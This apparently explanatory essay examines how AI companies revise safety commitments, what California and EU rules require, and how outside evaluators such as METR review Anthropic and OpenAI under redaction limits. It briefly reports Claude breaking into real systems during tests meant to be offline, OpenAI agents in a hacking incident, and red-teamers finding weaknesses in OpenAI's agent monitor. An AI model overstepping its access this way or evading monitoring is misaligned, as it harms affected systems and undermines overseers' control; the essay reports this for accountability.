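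### Promises that depend on rivals

Some of the most disputed changes let a company promise less because of what its competitors do. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it lower the safeguards it requires of its own models if a rival releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also publicly acknowledge the change and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer".

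OpenAI justifies the clause by marginal risk, meaning that its own safeguards achieve less once a rival's model without safeguards is available. It announced the clause openly in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

Critics still objected. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, took the clause as a sign that "none of what they say about AI safety is carved in stone" (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, said the "race to the bottom" was speeding up.

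The conditions limit such a race less than they seem to. Suppose safeguards are rated from 0 to 100, OpenAI's are at 80, and a rival releases a dangerous model with safeguards at 20. OpenAI could then drop to 21 and still be more protective than its rival. The only condition that could stop it is that OpenAI itself must judge that the drop would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. Even if it judges correctly, small increases could add up across companies, as with open weights.

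Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, drops that unconditional commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

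Anthropic called this a collective action problem. If it paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose the chance to do safety research on the strongest models. It kept a narrower promise. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

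Google DeepMind made a similar change in September 2025. According to Zhu, its revised framework lets the company consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models when deciding whether to release it. The previous version had no such provision. Zhu also found that DeepMind's announcement did not fully identify any of the revision's 17 changes that weakened, removed or moved a commitment.

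The clauses take effect at different times. OpenAI's original promise stands until a rival releases a dangerous model, and the public should then hear about any change. Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise in advance, while acknowledging that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

### Learning or retreat?

A company may change a promise because it has learned something. If it finds that one of its tests is useless, it should replace the test, and critics who treat every revision as a betrayal discourage companies from improving their frameworks. To judge whether a change reflects learning or a weaker commitment, a reader can ask what the company has learned since it made the promise and whether outsiders can still check the new version.

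OpenAI had a reasonable case for its decision on persuasion. The company said that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm, and a safety researcher from outside OpenAI told Goldman and Kahn that the risk is difficult to test before release. Oren Etzioni, whose nonprofit TrueMedia offers tools against AI-manipulated content, thought the change was a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive. These views are compatible, since a growing risk can still be hard to test. OpenAI could have made the change easier to judge by reporting how much political manipulation it later caught.

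Some smaller changes look more like retreat, because they replaced a number with a general phrase. Google DeepMind used to illustrate its threshold for models that speed up AI research with the example of doubling the pace of 2020 to 2024. The new wording is "substantially accelerating from historical rates", and the company described the definitions as "sharpened" when it announced the change. Until June 2026, xAI had promised to keep its models' rate of dishonesty on a test called MASK below 50%. That limit was lenient, but anyone who ran the test could have detected a breach. xAI now promises to judge whether each risk is "acceptable". The companies may not have wanted to avoid scrutiny, but outsiders can no longer show that either has passed its threshold.

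A legal minimum can also weaken a voluntary promise. Microsoft said it had changed its review schedule to match "regulatory obligations", and the European code requires only one review every twelve months. The code was meant to raise standards, but it may have given Microsoft a reason to do half as many reviews as before.

Anthropic's change is harder to classify. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic writes that the policy had always allowed the company to drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He also concedes that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". Anyone who had heard only that Anthropic would pause would have missed the partial warning in the full policy.

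In the same revision, Anthropic introduced a safety roadmap, a list of public goals that it says it will try not to make less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them". By that standard, dropping the unconditional pause was at least partly a retreat, since Anthropic said it wanted commitments that were "still achievable in the current environment". The change may also have been right, because keeping the promise would make the world less safe if a pause by one company only gave the lead to less careful ones.

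But every company can use this argument, and if they all do, nobody holds back. Suppose three companies each say they will delay a dangerous model only if the other two do. All three will delay if they can check on one another, but otherwise each will go ahead for fear that the others will, even though all three would have preferred to wait. The strongest evidence of good faith would therefore be helping to make these conditional promises usable, for example by agreeing on a common threshold or letting an outside body confirm that each company has stopped.

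Anthropic also promised to publish risk reports every three to six months and to seek outside reviews of them, and outsiders can check whether it does. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute reported that the largest AI companies had weakened key commitments, but it still ranked Anthropic first, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anthropic's grade was only a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C.

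### What the law requires companies to publish

Since January 1, 2026, some of these promises have been legally binding in California. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. According to Fortune (2026), this requirement applies to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. The framework must cover catastrophic risks, which the law defines as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

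The act also forbids misleading statements about compliance. A California State Assembly analysis shows that lawmakers softened the bill before passing it by exempting false statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances, and by cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than 18 hours. For the largest developers, damage to their reputation would probably matter more than the fine.

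Some information stays private even under the act. Companies send summaries of their risk assessments for models they use only internally to the state, which keeps them confidential. The state will also publish only anonymous yearly summaries of safety incidents, so outsiders may not learn which company had one. Employees responsible for managing AI risk are often the only people who could know that a published statement is false. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) describes a partial remedy: the act protects these employees if they report a serious danger or a violation, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally.

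The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it must maintain a safety framework and review it at least once a year. They must send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed, so the regulator gets more information than the public does. The code helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, which allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaches such as giving regulators misleading information.

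Zhu points out that neither set of rules requires a company to list each material change. A company can justify a revision in general terms and leave readers to find the weakened commitments themselves. The strict silent revision rate was 60 percent for three revisions before the California act took effect and 67 percent for five afterward. Eight revisions are too few to judge the law's effect, but they show no improvement so far. Requiring companies to list every change, and whether it strengthened or weakened a commitment, would add little work, since they already know what they edited.

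### The first alleged breach

In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, soon accused OpenAI of breaking the California act. The group said that OpenAI's framework requires special protection in case a High-risk model acts against its developer's intentions, for instance by deceiving people or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had not put this protection in place.

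OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said that the extra protection was necessary only for a model that could also work independently over long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the law, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

The framework's text partly supports both sides. In it, OpenAI states that models rated High "must have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the associated risk" before release, and it makes no exception for models that can't work alone. But OpenAI also lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the arguments it might use to show that a misaligned model is safe. OpenAI's reading is therefore plausible if the model really lacked that capability.

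OpenAI was more confident of that than its evidence justified. It relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgment, and admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project noted that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped rankings for completing tasks independently.

OpenAI also explained how it interpreted the promise in the safety report it released with the model, not in the framework beforehand. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it had always interpreted the promise this way or adopted that interpretation when it needed one. Publishing a revised framework, with reasons, a month before the release would have removed that doubt.

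In February, the California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. If the case reaches a court, the vague wording may help OpenAI, because a company can more easily show good faith when its promise has two reasonable readings. The good-faith exemption covers what a company says about its compliance, though, and wouldn't necessarily excuse a failure to follow the framework. In August, Fortune reported that OpenAI, which had lobbied against the act a year earlier, was asking California to make it stricter.

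## Read an outside evaluator's report for what it could see and say

In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI held the best evidence of how well the model could work on its own. Outside evaluators sometimes see such evidence, but usually on terms the company sets. An announcement that independent experts have reviewed a safety claim therefore means little until readers know those terms.

Six questions cover most of those terms:

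1. *Who chose the scope?* An evaluator who agrees to check one chapter of a company's report has no view on the rest.
2. *What did the evaluator see?* It might have read a summary, examined raw data, interviewed staff or run the model.
3. *Who paid, and with what?* Free use of a model, future access and job offers count as well as money.
4. *Could the company block the review or redact it?* Redaction is the removal of material before publication, at the company's request.
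5. *Does the evaluator disclose the redactions?*
6. *Does the conclusion depend on evidence that readers can't see?*

If a company withholds a document from the evaluator, the evaluator may reach the wrong conclusion. If the company redacts the document afterward, the conclusion is as sound as before, but readers can't check it. If the company can veto publication, it can affect which reviews readers see. Suppose evaluators write ten honest reviews of a company, five favorable and five critical, and the company blocks four of the critical ones. Readers would see five favorable reviews and one critical one.

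### How much an audit can assure

Miles Brundage, who led the 2020 work on verifiable claims, and a new group of colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026). The levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, describe how much confidence an audit can justify. At higher levels, auditors get deeper access and rely less on the company's word. At the lowest, they examine a particular system for a limited time and with limited access, much as outside evaluators have usually done so far. At the highest, they check the company continuously, using methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them. Such an audit would be strong enough to support an international treaty.

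The level describes how strong the check was, not whether the model is safe. Suppose a company has 100 records of how its model behaved, five of which show serious trouble. An auditor who reads 20 records that the company picked may easily miss all five. If the auditor picks 20 at random, the chance of missing all five is about 32 percent, and with 60 it falls below 1 percent. But if the company left the five bad records off the list the auditor picks from, the auditor won't find them however many records it reads. Much of the difference between the highest and lowest levels is whether the auditor checks that the list is complete.

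A list can also be incomplete by accident, and a company may discover this while preparing material for an outside evaluator, before the evaluator has reached any conclusion. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during tests that were supposed to be offline. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, staff assembling transcripts to share with METR, the nonprofit evaluator, noticed a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

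### A sound conclusion from weak evidence

METR has reviewed Anthropic's safety reports several times since October 2025. Its May 2026 review shows why an evaluator's agreement needs careful reading. In its February Risk Report, Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but did not think the report adequately supported it.

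Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of its staff about how they used the model. METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a randomized trial by METR (2025), experienced programmers took 19 percent longer to finish tasks when they were allowed to use AI tools, although they thought the tools were making them faster.

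Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". How much this matters depends on how a company uses the survey. Suppose 20 employees are asked whether a model could replace a junior researcher, and 19 say no while one leaves the question blank. By the method used earlier for scores of zero, 20 noes would be consistent with up to 14 percent of all staff thinking yes, and 19 noes with up to 15 percent, so counting the blank as a no barely changes the estimate. But if the company investigates further whenever anyone says yes, the missing answer could have been a yes that led to an investigation.

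METR's objection to the argument itself was more serious. Anthropic had focused on whether a model could fully automate research, but METR pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research before reaching that point, which could also be dangerous.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had only had the evidence Anthropic published. It agreed because of what had emerged since the release of Opus 4.6, including METR's own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. So Anthropic could truthfully say that METR agreed with it, but that would leave out METR's finding that the published evidence was inadequate, and a critic who quoted only that finding would leave out the agreement.

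METR reviewed the report as it first received it, then wrote an updated review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make. It recommends the original review. A reader who compared only the improved report with the updated review would think Anthropic's first version was better than it was.

A company can also withhold evidence without redacting anything. METR noted in the updated review that the report contained no specific redactions for it to comment on, but relied substantially on private evidence, including internal tests and the staff survey. METR didn't assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. In March, METR (2026) had judged the redactions in another Anthropic report on Opus 4.6 against four stated criteria. An evaluator can judge redactions well only if it sees the text with and without them, as METR did for its first review of Anthropic, the *Review of the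 Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

### From a veto to redaction by category

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wanted to be publicly accountable but couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users and some was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see the private information and publish their evidence and conclusions.

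*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the details of the arrangement. Six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment staff. Anthropic can't veto what they publish. It can require redactions, but only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

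Five days later, METR published a review that Anthropic had the right to veto, and Anthropic could also have redacted any part of it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explained in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they had begun the work before the new terms. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report from August and called their own work "relatively lightweight". Anyone who went by the publication date would have assumed that the reviewers had much better access and stronger rights than they did.

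Anthropic made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues said its feedback didn't change any of their conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but it is weaker evidence about how the veto worked in general, because readers might never hear of a review that a company blocked. An evaluator who knows about a veto may also soften their criticism from the start.

The new terms fix the most obvious problem, but their effect still depends heavily on how broadly Anthropic reads the categories. "Information about the design of its models" could mean a detailed diagram or almost anything about how a model works. The first review that METR both starts and finishes under these terms will be the best test, especially if METR counts the redactions in each category and says which ones it considers unjustified.

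### Twice as fast, with most of the key evidence removed

On November 5, METR published its most detailed examination of Anthropic so far, estimating how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

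METR took no payment from Anthropic but received free tokens, which it used mostly to analyze data. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) lists METR's lack of unrestricted access to unreleased models among the study's limitations. This was a limitation, but METR hadn't asked to try those models, as *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains. A company deserves much less blame for not granting a request that nobody made than for refusing one. Anthropic did, however, have the right to turn down individual requests, and midway through the study it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR hadn't reached any conclusion about this by then, so readers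 shouldn't assume that the findings would have been bad, but Anthropic evidently had a good deal of control over the study's scope.

#### What METR estimated

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only *well-specified tasks*, which have clear instructions and answers that someone can grade. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

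The public evidence is mainly Anthropic's adaptation of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. On a scale where the index used to rise by 10 points a year, METR's main estimate is that it has been rising by 19 points a year since October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 15 to 28. But that interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the same data give 11 to 29 points a year, and including models from other companies gives 14.

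METR suggested two possible reasons for that last figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, which would make the later rise look too steep, or its models may be less specialized in benchmarks than its rivals' models. Many of the benchmarks are also nearly saturated, which makes recent progress harder to measure.

Including unreleased models raised the estimate. The scores of later internal models make it harder to believe that Mythos was a single jump and that progress was otherwise no faster than before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that anyone who looked only at public models could have argued this. Outsiders could not see the internal models' scores until METR published them, which is a good argument for giving evaluators access.

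METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of it, but stressed that this was very uncertain. Employees disagreed about how much was due to AI, and one said hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR sensibly treated this as very loose evidence, given what its 2025 trial had found about programmers' impressions.

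#### What readers couldn't see

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. This included estimates of how quickly the company's training methods were improving, some intermediate measures of progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR said which kinds of evidence it could not discuss, and that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

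METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic had the right to redact "any non-public information" and doesn't mention narrow categories. Those terms were broader than the ones Anthropic had announced in October, three weeks earlier, perhaps because the work had begun two months before the announcement. The November assessment therefore doesn't show how the new terms work.

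The public figures support the claim that Anthropic sped up, though at the low end of METR's range it hardly did. The narrower claim that it is moving about twice as fast depends partly on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that this private evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be so, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to put it together. Publishing all the evidence might therefore have made the argument better informed without settling it.

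Anthropic justified the redactions by saying the information "could accelerate other AI developers". That is plausible for the details of a training method but less convincing for a rough summary. METR could have said, for instance, whether each redacted measure raised or lowered its estimate. Readers could then have told whether the hidden evidence mostly agreed with the public figure or moved METR's estimate away from it. A rival could not have built much with that, though Anthropic might object that even the direction reveals which methods are working.

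### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR's access also let it compare what Anthropic had told the public with what it had written privately. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that this was more likely too high than too low. But it also said, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

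METR also used the private report's numbers to calculate the acceleration implied by one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and got 1.97. At that rate, one year brings 1.97 years of progress at the old pace, about 11 days short of two years. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public wording wasn't false if Anthropic's central estimate was right, but it was incomplete. Someone who read only "not yet" would think that a factor of 2 was still some way off and that Anthropic was sure it hadn't reached it. The private version supports neither conclusion. If Anthropic put the chance that it had already passed 2 at, say, 40 percent, then "not yet" stated as fact something Anthropic thought only somewhat more likely than not. Only someone who had seen the private version could have pointed this out.

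METR's November estimate doesn't prove that Anthropic was wrong in August, because the estimate covers October and includes acceleration from every cause. If Anthropic was progressing at twice the old rate, and AI was responsible for 80 percent of the extra progress, AI alone would have raised the rate to 1.8 times the old one, which is still below 2.

The difference matters because Anthropic has a threshold for how much AI may speed up research before the company must take the risk more seriously. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also published on November 5, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. But METR thought it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in a post that Mowshowitz quotes. From her reading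 of the assessment and Anthropic's policy, she thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

A model can cross a warning line while the risk is still low, because a warning is supposed to come before the danger. But who is right about whether the line has been crossed depends on its wording. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on changes to that threshold, so Anthropic revised the standard in the same document that applied it. A reader should test the July models against both versions, as with any other revised promise. The document also includes Claude's review of the report's misalignment assessment, which may have caught some errors but can't count as an outside opinion.

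### What Anthropic told Parliament

After the November assessment, a committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for the basis of the redactions. Pip White, who runs Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, answered on December 4 in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White said the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information.

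White gave two reasons for the redactions, that the information was "highly commercially sensitive" and that it could accelerate other developers. The explanation METR had quoted in November included only the second, although it did call the information confidential. The same fact can support both reasons, since a method that would help a rival catch up is commercially valuable for that reason. Outsiders therefore can't use the redactions as evidence of Anthropic's concern for safety, because a company that cared only about its lead would have made the same ones.

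The most useful sentence in the letter is "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." White called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, had made a similar admission in November, according to Brinsa. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. His agreement gives those conclusions some support, since he has presumably seen the redacted evidence, but he isn't independent of Anthropic.

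Anthropic could let an outsider check the unredacted assessment without publishing it. Parliamentary committees can take evidence in private, and the government's AI Security Institute already tests Anthropic's models and handles confidential material. The institute could read the assessment and tell a committee whether METR's conclusions follow from it. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to see the full report and supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic, which would not depend on the company's permission.

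The table compares METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, its assessment of acceleration, and the new terms.

| Review | What METR saw | Limits on what readers see | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated research, May 8 | Anthropic's February report and some private material | Much of the evidence was never public | Risk very low, but the report's evidence was inadequate |
| Misalignment, October 20 | Anthropic's internal August report only | Anthropic could veto or redact; it did neither | Conclusions unchanged by Anthropic's feedback |
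| Automated research, November 5 | The private August report and extensive internal data | Anthropic could redact any private information | Risk low, but early warning threshold plausibly crossed |
| Acceleration, November 5 | Internal scores, data on computing and staff, about 15 interviews | Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence | Progress about twice as fast, perhaps 1.3 to 3 times |
| New terms, announced October 15 | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff see | No veto; redaction in preset categories | Too early to judge |

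The October 20 review would rank near the bottom of the scale in *Frontier AI Auditing* because the reviewers had to take Anthropic's account largely as given. The acceleration assessment went much deeper, but it was temporary, and METR depended on Anthropic for the data. Placing a team inside the company is a step toward continuous checking, but it wouldn't yet work against a company determined to deceive.

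### OpenAI's evaluators and its dismissed researchers

OpenAI also works with METR. METR's *Updates* lists an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, published the day OpenAI announced the model. It also lists an exercise in which one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. They found several new weaknesses. Bot Mutiny reports that their findings describe the system as it was on or before July 21, three months before publication, and that OpenAI says it has repaired the weaknesses that affected systems in use. METR hasn't verified the repairs. Earlier in the year, a METR employee spent three weeks on a similar exercise at Anthropic and also found new weaknesses, so such findings alone don't show which company's monitoring is worse.

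OpenAI has redacted varying amounts of METR's work, as has Anthropic. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, the redactions covered details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. Sato, a member of METR's staff, wrote that none of them affected the conclusions. The November assessment of Anthropic also contains redactions, but its readers were in a very different position to judge the conclusions. Whether a conclusion depends on the missing material matters more than how many passages are missing.

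METR also investigated a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's AI agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. METR describes its work as a "brief independent investigation" of how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. On July 28, METR had published a list of questions that a thorough outside investigation of such behavior should answer, along with the access investigators might need. Readers can compare the brief investigation with that list to see how much it covered.

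Such investigations depend on employees who are willing to talk, so a dispute at OpenAI that autumn is relevant. On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) covers both sides. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he had been told the problem was how he communicated with it.

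Both accounts could be partly true. OpenAI could have had a rule against sharing certain documents, and the researcher could have broken it while doing what he believed his job with METR required. He would then have broken a rule, as OpenAI says, and lost his job over contact with an evaluator, as he says. They would still disagree about whether the rule was reasonable and whether firing him was fair.

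Outsiders can establish that OpenAI dismissed the three researchers and what each side said about it, but not what the researchers shared, whether OpenAI's agreement with METR allowed it, or whether OpenAI had punished other employees for similar breaches. Someone who read the rule, the agreement and the messages could answer most of these questions. If the documents are too sensitive to publish, OpenAI could show them to a neutral lawyer. METR knows what it received, though it may not be free to say.

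In a letter, the three researchers said they feared that messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate. An employee who isn't sure what the rule allows will probably tell an evaluator less after seeing three colleagues lose their jobs. OpenAI could reduce the damage by publishing what staff may tell evaluators. Anthropic says it encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues working on the same risks, and METR will be able to report whether they do.

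### Google, Meta and xAI

Much less is public about outside evaluation at the other large American developers. Google and Meta took part, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in a pilot on the risks from AI agents that companies use internally. The evaluator, METR, said in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that, except where noted, no company had redacted anything important to METR's conclusions. This helps readers find the exceptions.

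The companies also had the right to leave the exercise silently. That probably made them more willing to join, but the list of participants therefore can't show who dropped out. xAI isn't on the list. It may have declined or left, or METR may never have asked it. As with the companies that reported no safety tests to the White House, the worst explanation isn't necessarily the most likely.

METR's list of updates, which runs to November 5, includes no separate review of Google, Meta or xAI. Other evaluators may have worked with them. Google said in 2025, for example, that the AI Security Institute had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. But outsiders have far less material for applying the six questions to these three companies than to Anthropic. Companies also have an incentive not to invite detailed reviews, because Anthropic has been criticized for its visible redactions and a company without such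 a review has nothing to redact.

Anthropic says that companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. A company could easily keep that pledge in a weak form by hiring a friendly consultant for a week and vetoing the result. Readers should look for the terms of access and publication, not just the evaluator's name.

### Is METR independent enough?

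In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let evaluators work inside the company and compared them to the supervisors who work on site at some banks. The blogger SE Gyges (2026) replied in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR can't do that job because it isn't independent, it doesn't have enough staff, and Anthropic can take away any authority METR has.

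The case about METR's independence begins with its own disclosures that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that a financial auditor with comparable relationships would have to withdraw. For instance, an accountant who had dated or lived with someone at a firm generally couldn't audit it.

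This is a reasonable worry, and disclosure doesn't remove it. Friends may give each other the benefit of the doubt without noticing. But few people understand how the most advanced models are trained, and many of them have worked with or know people at the leading companies. A rule as strict as the one for accountants might leave only evaluators who don't know what to look for. As a compromise, METR could do the technical work and people without such ties could check its main judgments.

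Money seems to be a smaller problem. METR took no payment for the acceleration assessment, and in August it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It doesn't need Anthropic's fees, but it can't do this kind of work without access. METR noted that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies. Anthropic's stated criteria for evaluators include holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. An evaluator that can't work without the company's cooperation will always fall somewhat short of the second criterion.

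METR's published findings are evidence that it doesn't simply approve whatever Anthropic writes. In May it said that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, and in November it thought that Anthropic's models might have crossed a warning line. But a finding that seems unwelcome doesn't prove that an evaluator is independent. A report that Anthropic is progressing twice as fast may alarm the public but impress investors, so it isn't clear that Anthropic would have wanted a lower number.

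SE Gyges wrote before the October terms, in which Anthropic gave up its veto, an important improvement on the arrangement the essay criticized. The terms also put six METR employees inside the company, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). If all six work full-time, they provide more than twice the weekly staff time of the acceleration assessment, but they are still a small team for a company whose own records include hundreds of millions of transcripts.

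The objection about authority is the hardest to answer. A bank can't dismiss its supervisors because it dislikes their questions, and the supervisors can demand documents and impose penalties. METR has neither this protection nor these powers. When Anthropic dropped the check on its computing power, METR could report that but couldn't insist on the check. Only a law could give an evaluator a right of access that the company can't withdraw. Until then, METR's strongest sanction is to leave and explain why in public, if its agreement allows that.

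More evaluators would also help, since a company would find it harder to dismiss several than one. Anthropic says it is already working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face. According to EconoTimes, Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Her employer may gain from this work, but her point about repeatable tests is a good one. If SecureBio or Accenture could repeat METR's analysis on the same private data, and publish its answer without first seeing METR's, readers would no longer have to rely on one team's judgment.

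## Weigh what each company gains if it is believed

Evaluators such as METR can examine only a small part of what AI companies say. For the rest, readers have to decide how far to trust a company that usually benefits from being believed. It helps to ask how likely the company would be to make a particular statement if it were true, and how likely if it were false. The bigger the difference, the stronger the statement is as evidence.

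### How a motive affects belief

Suppose a company announces that AI has sped up its research, and a reader had thought this equally likely to be true or false. Suppose also that the company would say so 90 percent of the time if it were true and, because the claim impresses investors, 60 percent of the time if it were false. Among 200 such companies, AI would have sped up research at 100, and 90 of those would announce it, but so would 60 of the other 100. The announcement would be true in 90 of 150 cases, so the reader should now think the claim 60 percent likely to be true.

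An outside evaluator then runs a test and gets a result four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds rise from 3:2 to 6:1, or about 86 percent. This calculation assumes the test is independent of the announcement. If the evaluator mostly repeated the company's own account, the calculation would count the same evidence twice.

A company that gains from being believed is more likely to make a claim even if it is false. If a reader starts at 50 percent, and a company with nothing to gain would make the claim 90 percent of the time if it were true but might make it only 10 percent of the time, by mistake, if it were false, the announcement would raise the reader's estimate to 90 percent. The estimate would stay at 50 percent if the company had so much to gain that it would make the claim 90 percent of the time whether or not it were true.

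Even then, the reader has no reason to go below 50. A motive can make a statement worthless as evidence, but the statement counts against the claim only if the company would be more likely to make it when the claim is false. That can happen if, for instance, only companies with a safety problem feel the need to reassure people. But a critic has to argue for this, and pointing out that the company profits isn't enough.

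### What makes a statement more credible

Outsiders can rarely put numbers on these chances, but they can look for things a company would have been unlikely to say or do unless it believed the safety reasons it gave.

A statement against a company's own interest is one sign that it can be believed. Anthropic made such a statement when the two companies tested each other's models and it judged OpenAI's o3 favorably. This probably did Anthropic little harm, because OpenAI praised Claude in return and both companies looked fair-minded.

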